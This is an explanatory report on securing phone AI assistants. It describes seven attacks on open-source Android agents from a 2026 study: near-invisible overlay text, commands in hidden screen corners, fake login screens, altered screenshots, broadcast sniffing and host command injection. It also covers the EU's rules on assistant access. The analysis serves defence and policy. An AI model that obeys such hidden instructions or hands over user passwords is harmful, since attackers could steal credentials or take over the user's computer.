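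The device can partly separate the user's speech from other sound. It could filter out the audio its own loudspeaker is playing, as Esposito and colleagues suggested for the Echo. It could also check the speaker's voice throughout the request instead of only during the wake word. Both measures can fail, and a device that misidentifies the speaker will treat a stranger's words as the user's commands. A cautious design would let speech from an uncertain source trigger only harmless actions and require a touch or an unlocked screen for the rest.

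Neither Apple nor Google describes a planner like CaMeL's in its published account of its defences. Apple says it designed Siri AI using some of the measures it recommends to developers, but doesn't say which. In 2025, Nassi and colleagues described Gemini's orchestrator as both making the plan and reading the titles of calendar events.

Like task-scoped permissions, CaMeL would suit App Intents and AppFunctions better than screen operation. When an assistant operates the screen, where it should tap depends on what the screen shows after the previous tap, so a planner can't write the whole program in advance.

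## Third-party assistants and who may be given deep access

Apple and Google can build defences into Siri and Gemini at every level because, unlike other companies that offer assistants, they also control the operating system. The phone's sandbox treats a start-up's assistant from an app store like any other app. To act in other apps as Siri and Gemini do, it needs either a way around the sandbox or official permission to pass through it. The European Union has ordered Google to provide such official access, and a dispute over the law behind that order has kept Siri AI off European iPhones.

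### How an installed assistant gets into other apps

*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes first-party agents, which come preinstalled with special access to the system, from third-party agents, which come from independent developers. Samsung's Bixby, a first-party agent, can use protected functions that ordinary apps can't, but this ties it closely to Samsung's phones.

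Third-party agents on Android mostly use features that Google built for something else. Accessibility services, for example, let screen readers and similar tools read the screen and press buttons for people with disabilities. An assistant can ask for the same broad access. Any app that has it receives text as the user enters it in other apps, even in password fields. The user has to switch the access on, but earlier research found that malicious apps disguised as utilities could get people to do so.

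Another borrowed feature is the Android Debug Bridge, which lets developers control a phone from a computer while testing their apps. An agent that uses it runs on the computer and works from screenshots, as Gemini does when it operates an app, but it has to copy each image to the computer and send each tap or piece of text back to the phone. The user has to leave the phone's debugging mode on.

iPhones don't normally let one installed app control another, so these workarounds are mainly an Android matter. A phone maker can also grant system privileges to another company's assistant, which then works much like a first-party agent.

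### Seven attacks on third-party agents

Zhang and colleagues tested five open-source agents that use the debug bridge: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Together the projects had more than 37,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2026. The researchers assumed that the user had installed a malicious app, and ran each attack 20 times per agent on two ordinary Android phones.

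Researchers found two weaknesses in agents. An agent relies on its screenshot to show what a person would see, and it sends commands and data through channels that nobody designed for that purpose.

Three attacks exploit the screenshot:

- **Faint text.** The malicious app covers the screen with a transparent layer containing text at 2% to 5% opacity, too faint for a person to notice. The model reads it anyway.
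- **Text outside the visible screen.** Phones have rounded corners and a cutout for the camera, but a screenshot is a full rectangle. The app writes in the parts that the user can't see.
- **A fake login screen.** When the agent opens WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, the malicious app covers it with an imitation. The agent enters the password the user gave it, and the imitation disappears.

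The hidden corners are larger than one might expect. If a corner has radius R, the hidden strip at distance y from the top edge has width

w = R − √(R² − (R − y)²)

On a Google Pixel 4, R is 132 pixels, so the strip is about 77 pixels wide at 12 pixels from the edge, which is enough for a short command in small print.

The other four attacks exploit the channels. Some agents save each screenshot in shared storage before copying it to the computer, which leaves 50 to 500 milliseconds in which a malicious app can alter the image. Some agents enter text by sending a broadcast, an Android message that other apps can register to receive, so a malicious app can register and read the text. An app with accessibility access can read the text no matter how the agent enters it. Several agents also paste the model's text into a command line on the computer without checking it. Text containing certain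 punctuation can end the intended command and start one of the attacker's.

| Attack | What the malicious app needs | What counted as success | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text | Permission to draw over other apps | The model read the text | All five |
| Text outside the visible screen | Permission to draw over other apps | The model read the text | All five |
| Fake login screen | Accessibility access | The agent tried to log in | All five |
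| Altered screenshot | Access to shared storage | The model read the added text or recognised an added icon | All but MobA |
| Listening to broadcasts | No permission | The app captured the text | Open-AutoGLM, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA |
| Reading text fields | Accessibility access | The app captured the text | All five |
| Command on the computer | Depends on how the text reaches the agent | A calculator program opened | All but Open-AutoGLM |

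Attacks almost always worked on the agents they applied to. Even at 2% opacity, all six models read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials. Mobile-Agent-v3 was vulnerable to all seven attacks, and each of the other agents was vulnerable to six.

But an assistant can read an instruction without obeying it. In the tests of faint text, the hidden message was a harmless sentence that didn't ask for anything. The attack on the computer is better evidence of control, because it counted as a success only if a program opened.

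The researchers also combined three attacks against AppAgent while it was handling a user's request to send a WeChat message. Faint text posing as a system notice made the agent wait before taking its next screenshot, which gave the malicious app more time to alter the image. The altered image contained an instruction to type different text, and the computer ran part of that text as a command. In the demonstration the command only wrote a harmless file, but a real attacker could have used the same method to take over the computer. The paper's abstract says this is possible without special permissions, but the demonstration needed permission to draw over other apps and to use shared storage.

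### Which flaws have a fix

Several of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes with known fixes. MobA resisted the screenshot attack because it sends the image to the computer without saving it on the phone. Developers can restrict broadcasts to a particular recipient and pass the model's text to the computer in a form that can't be run as a command.

The screenshot is harder to secure. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising its contrast before the model sees it, which should expose or wash out some faint text, but not all. They say hidden corners have no straightforward software fix and call masking them a workaround. Masking may still be good enough, since Android reports the size of the corners. For fake login screens, they suggest checking which app is in front before and after each action. An agent can't tell a real screen from a good copy by sight, and Android provides no trustworthy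 sign for it to check.

For accessibility access, they recommend protecting shared memory and deleting temporary files, but neither measure addresses the attack, because the malicious app reads the text from the field where the agent enters it. An agent could avoid this by letting the user type passwords, though the app would then capture what the user types.

They also warn that hidden text can cause the model to classify a dangerous step as routine, which is another reason not to rely on the model to trigger confirmation requests.

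Reporting the flaws was also difficult, because the projects' GitHub pages had no private channel for security reports and the flaws didn't clearly fall within the reporting programmes of the large companies the researchers contacted.

The study shows the risks that arise when developers have to build an assistant out of debugging tools. It tested no built-in agents, so it doesn't show that third-party agents are less safe than built-in ones. An official interface could remove the need for a computer, shared files and broadcasts, and so prevent some of the worst attacks. A model could still follow instructions that a stranger has written inside a legitimate app, which is a problem for Gemini as well.

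### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, avoided using the debug bridge by working with a phone maker. In December 2025 it released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, made by ZTE. The assistant had a system permission, unavailable to ordinary apps, that let it simulate touches in other apps. For example, it could compare prices across several shopping apps and prepare an order.

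Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out or refusing to let them log in. The assistant also met resistance from some banking and shopping apps. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had done nothing special and that Doubao might have set off existing security checks. That is plausible, because criminals also use software to control apps, and an app can't easily distinguish that software from an assistant. The companies behind the apps also had a commercial reason to resist, because an assistant that shops for the user doesn't look at advertisements.

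ByteDance soon switched off Doubao's ability to operate WeChat. It then restricted the assistant in financial apps and some games, and stopped people from using it to collect rewards apps offer for activity.

ZTE and the phone's owner had agreed to Doubao's access, but the apps' developers hadn't. Unlike declared actions, screen operation doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so a developer who objects can only try to detect the assistant and block it.

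### What the EU requires of Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS and iPadOS, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one for Android. Under Article 6(7), both must give other companies access, free of charge, to the same operating system features that their own services use. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, gatekeepers may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity if they can justify them.

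On 16 July 2026, the Commission decided how this applies to AI assistants on Android. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, many of the important functions were almost exclusively available to Gemini. The decision covers 11 features, including:

- waking an assistant with its own spoken phrase
- searching data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share
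- receiving live input from the microphone, camera and screen
- running actions that apps offer through AppFunctions
- operating apps' screens through Computer Control

The user must be able to consent to each kind of access. Google has until 1 August 2027 to comply, and another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

For declared actions, the Commission says that both the app and the user choose which tasks to make available, but its description of screen operation mentions only the user's consent. A conflict like the one over Doubao could therefore happen in Europe too.

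On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which lists it as in force.

### Why Siri AI isn't on European iPhones

Apple announced on 8 June 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, that the assistant wouldn't come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with iOS 27. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple argues that launching it there would require the company to give any other assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, without essential protections. Apple says it offered an intermediary, called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission rejected this.

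The Commission replies that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching Siri AI, and that Apple alone decided not to. It says Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law "beyond asking for an exemption from the law of 18+ months". It argues that such a delay could have entrenched Apple's position in a new market.

The two accounts may well describe the same plan. Apple calls it a gradual rollout, while the Commission sees a year and a half in which Siri AI has access that its competitors lack. Apple doesn't explain in its statement how Trusted System Agent would check an assistant's actions, so outsiders can't judge whether it was a serious safeguard or mainly a way to keep control.

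Apple and the EU kept talking, including in a video call on 30 June between Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). But in October, Apple said that its HomeView smart-home hub wouldn't be available in the EU either, because Siri AI was still missing from iOS there. Apple gave no date for a change, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026).

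### The case for keeping assistants out

Apple's main security argument is sound. Nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and an assistant that can read messages, make purchases and act in any app is a valuable target whoever makes it. If a user gives deep access to three assistants, an attacker needs to fool only one of them.

The assistant itself could also be malicious. The apps in *Who Asked for My Data?* had to trick an agent into fetching private data, but a fake assistant could ask the user for access and take the data directly. Consent is weak protection here, because a user can't see how well an assistant resists attacks or what its developer does with the data.

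Google's limits on Android have a similar justification. Only preinstalled assistants can use Computer Control, so a malicious app that a user downloads can't request it, even if it deceives the user. Opening the feature to other companies means replacing that simple rule with a judgement about which of them to trust.

Apple also had reason to expect a strict reading of the law. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, describes an earlier decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones, in which the Commission held that a gatekeeper can't choose which companies benefit and that the exception covers the system's integrity but not security or privacy in general.

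### The case for opening official routes

The opposing argument is that people will use other assistants anyway, and that an official interface is safer than a workaround. Zhang and colleagues' results support this for Android. The system can check an AppFunctions call more easily than a tap, and the user doesn't have to leave a developer tool running.

The argument is weaker for iPhones, where these workarounds mostly don't exist, so Apple can refuse access without leading many people to use debugging tools. But third-party assistants still reach private data by other routes, as ChatGPT did when users connected it to Gmail, and Apple's protections on the phone don't apply to those routes.

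Built-in assistants can be exploited too. A calendar invitation made Gemini open a smart-home window, and before Apple fixed the flaw that Rambo found, an app could answer Siri's confirmation questions itself. These failures show that Apple and Google shouldn't be able to treat their own assistants as trusted by default and everyone else's as dangerous, although they don't show that a smaller company would do better.

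Apple's position on the Mac also complicates its case. Siri AI is available in the EU on macOS, which isn't subject to the gatekeeper rules (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*). Mac users can already give another company's agent access to almost everything on the disk. Apple's position is still consistent, because it objects to what it would have to open on the iPhone, not to Siri AI itself, and it is tightening disk access on the Mac. But the Mac shows that Apple can accept a system in which users give outside agents access, provided Apple sets the conditions.

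### Conditions on access

Under the July decision on Android, Google may require certification before another assistant can use five of the 11 features: AppFunctions and similar integration, screen operation, control of system settings, central access to apps' data, and suggestions based on what the user is doing. This undercuts the claim that the DMA leaves no room for safeguards. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May. Google and independent certifiers will then have four weeks to assess each application.

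The decision applies only to Google, and the Commission published it more than five weeks after Apple's announcement. Still, it gives Apple a model the Commission has already accepted. Apple could propose something similar for the iPhone without asking for an 18-month head start.

According to Wolters Kluwer, an assistant will have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer will have to keep up with new vulnerabilities and monitor how well the assistant resists them. Google can temporarily suspend an assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. The analysis criticises these rules because they let Google judge its competitors. Google also approves the independent certifiers and appoints the body that hears appeals. The phrase "adequately hardened" is so vague that the Commission will struggle to tell a fair refusal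 from an anticompetitive one.

If certifiers used a precise test with a fixed set of injections, a developer could train an assistant to resist those and little else, much as Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks but not new ones. Certifiers would need to write new attacks for each assistant, which is hard to do well in four weeks. The developer can also change the model the day after certification, as SRLabs did with its voice skills after they passed review. A certificate would mean more if a major change to the model required a new test.

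The choice of restricted features is also debatable, because the five don't include live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which can reveal as much as an app's stored data. An uncertified assistant couldn't use Computer Control to send a message, but it could presumably send what it saw and heard to its developer over the internet. The main protection against this is the user's consent, under the same conditions that apply to Google.

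Certification is an assessment of whether a company and its model deserve trust, but rules in the operating system can protect the user even when the company and model are untrustworthy. Android could limit every assistant to the access that the current task needs, write the confirmation questions itself, and refuse any payment that the user hasn't approved on a system screen. The same code would check Gemini and its competitors, so Google couldn't use it to favour its own product.

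This seems compatible with the decision, which requires competitors' access to be as effective as Google's and free of unnecessary "user friction". Google probably couldn't require people to confirm every action by another company's assistant while letting Gemini act without confirmation, but it could require confirmation for both.
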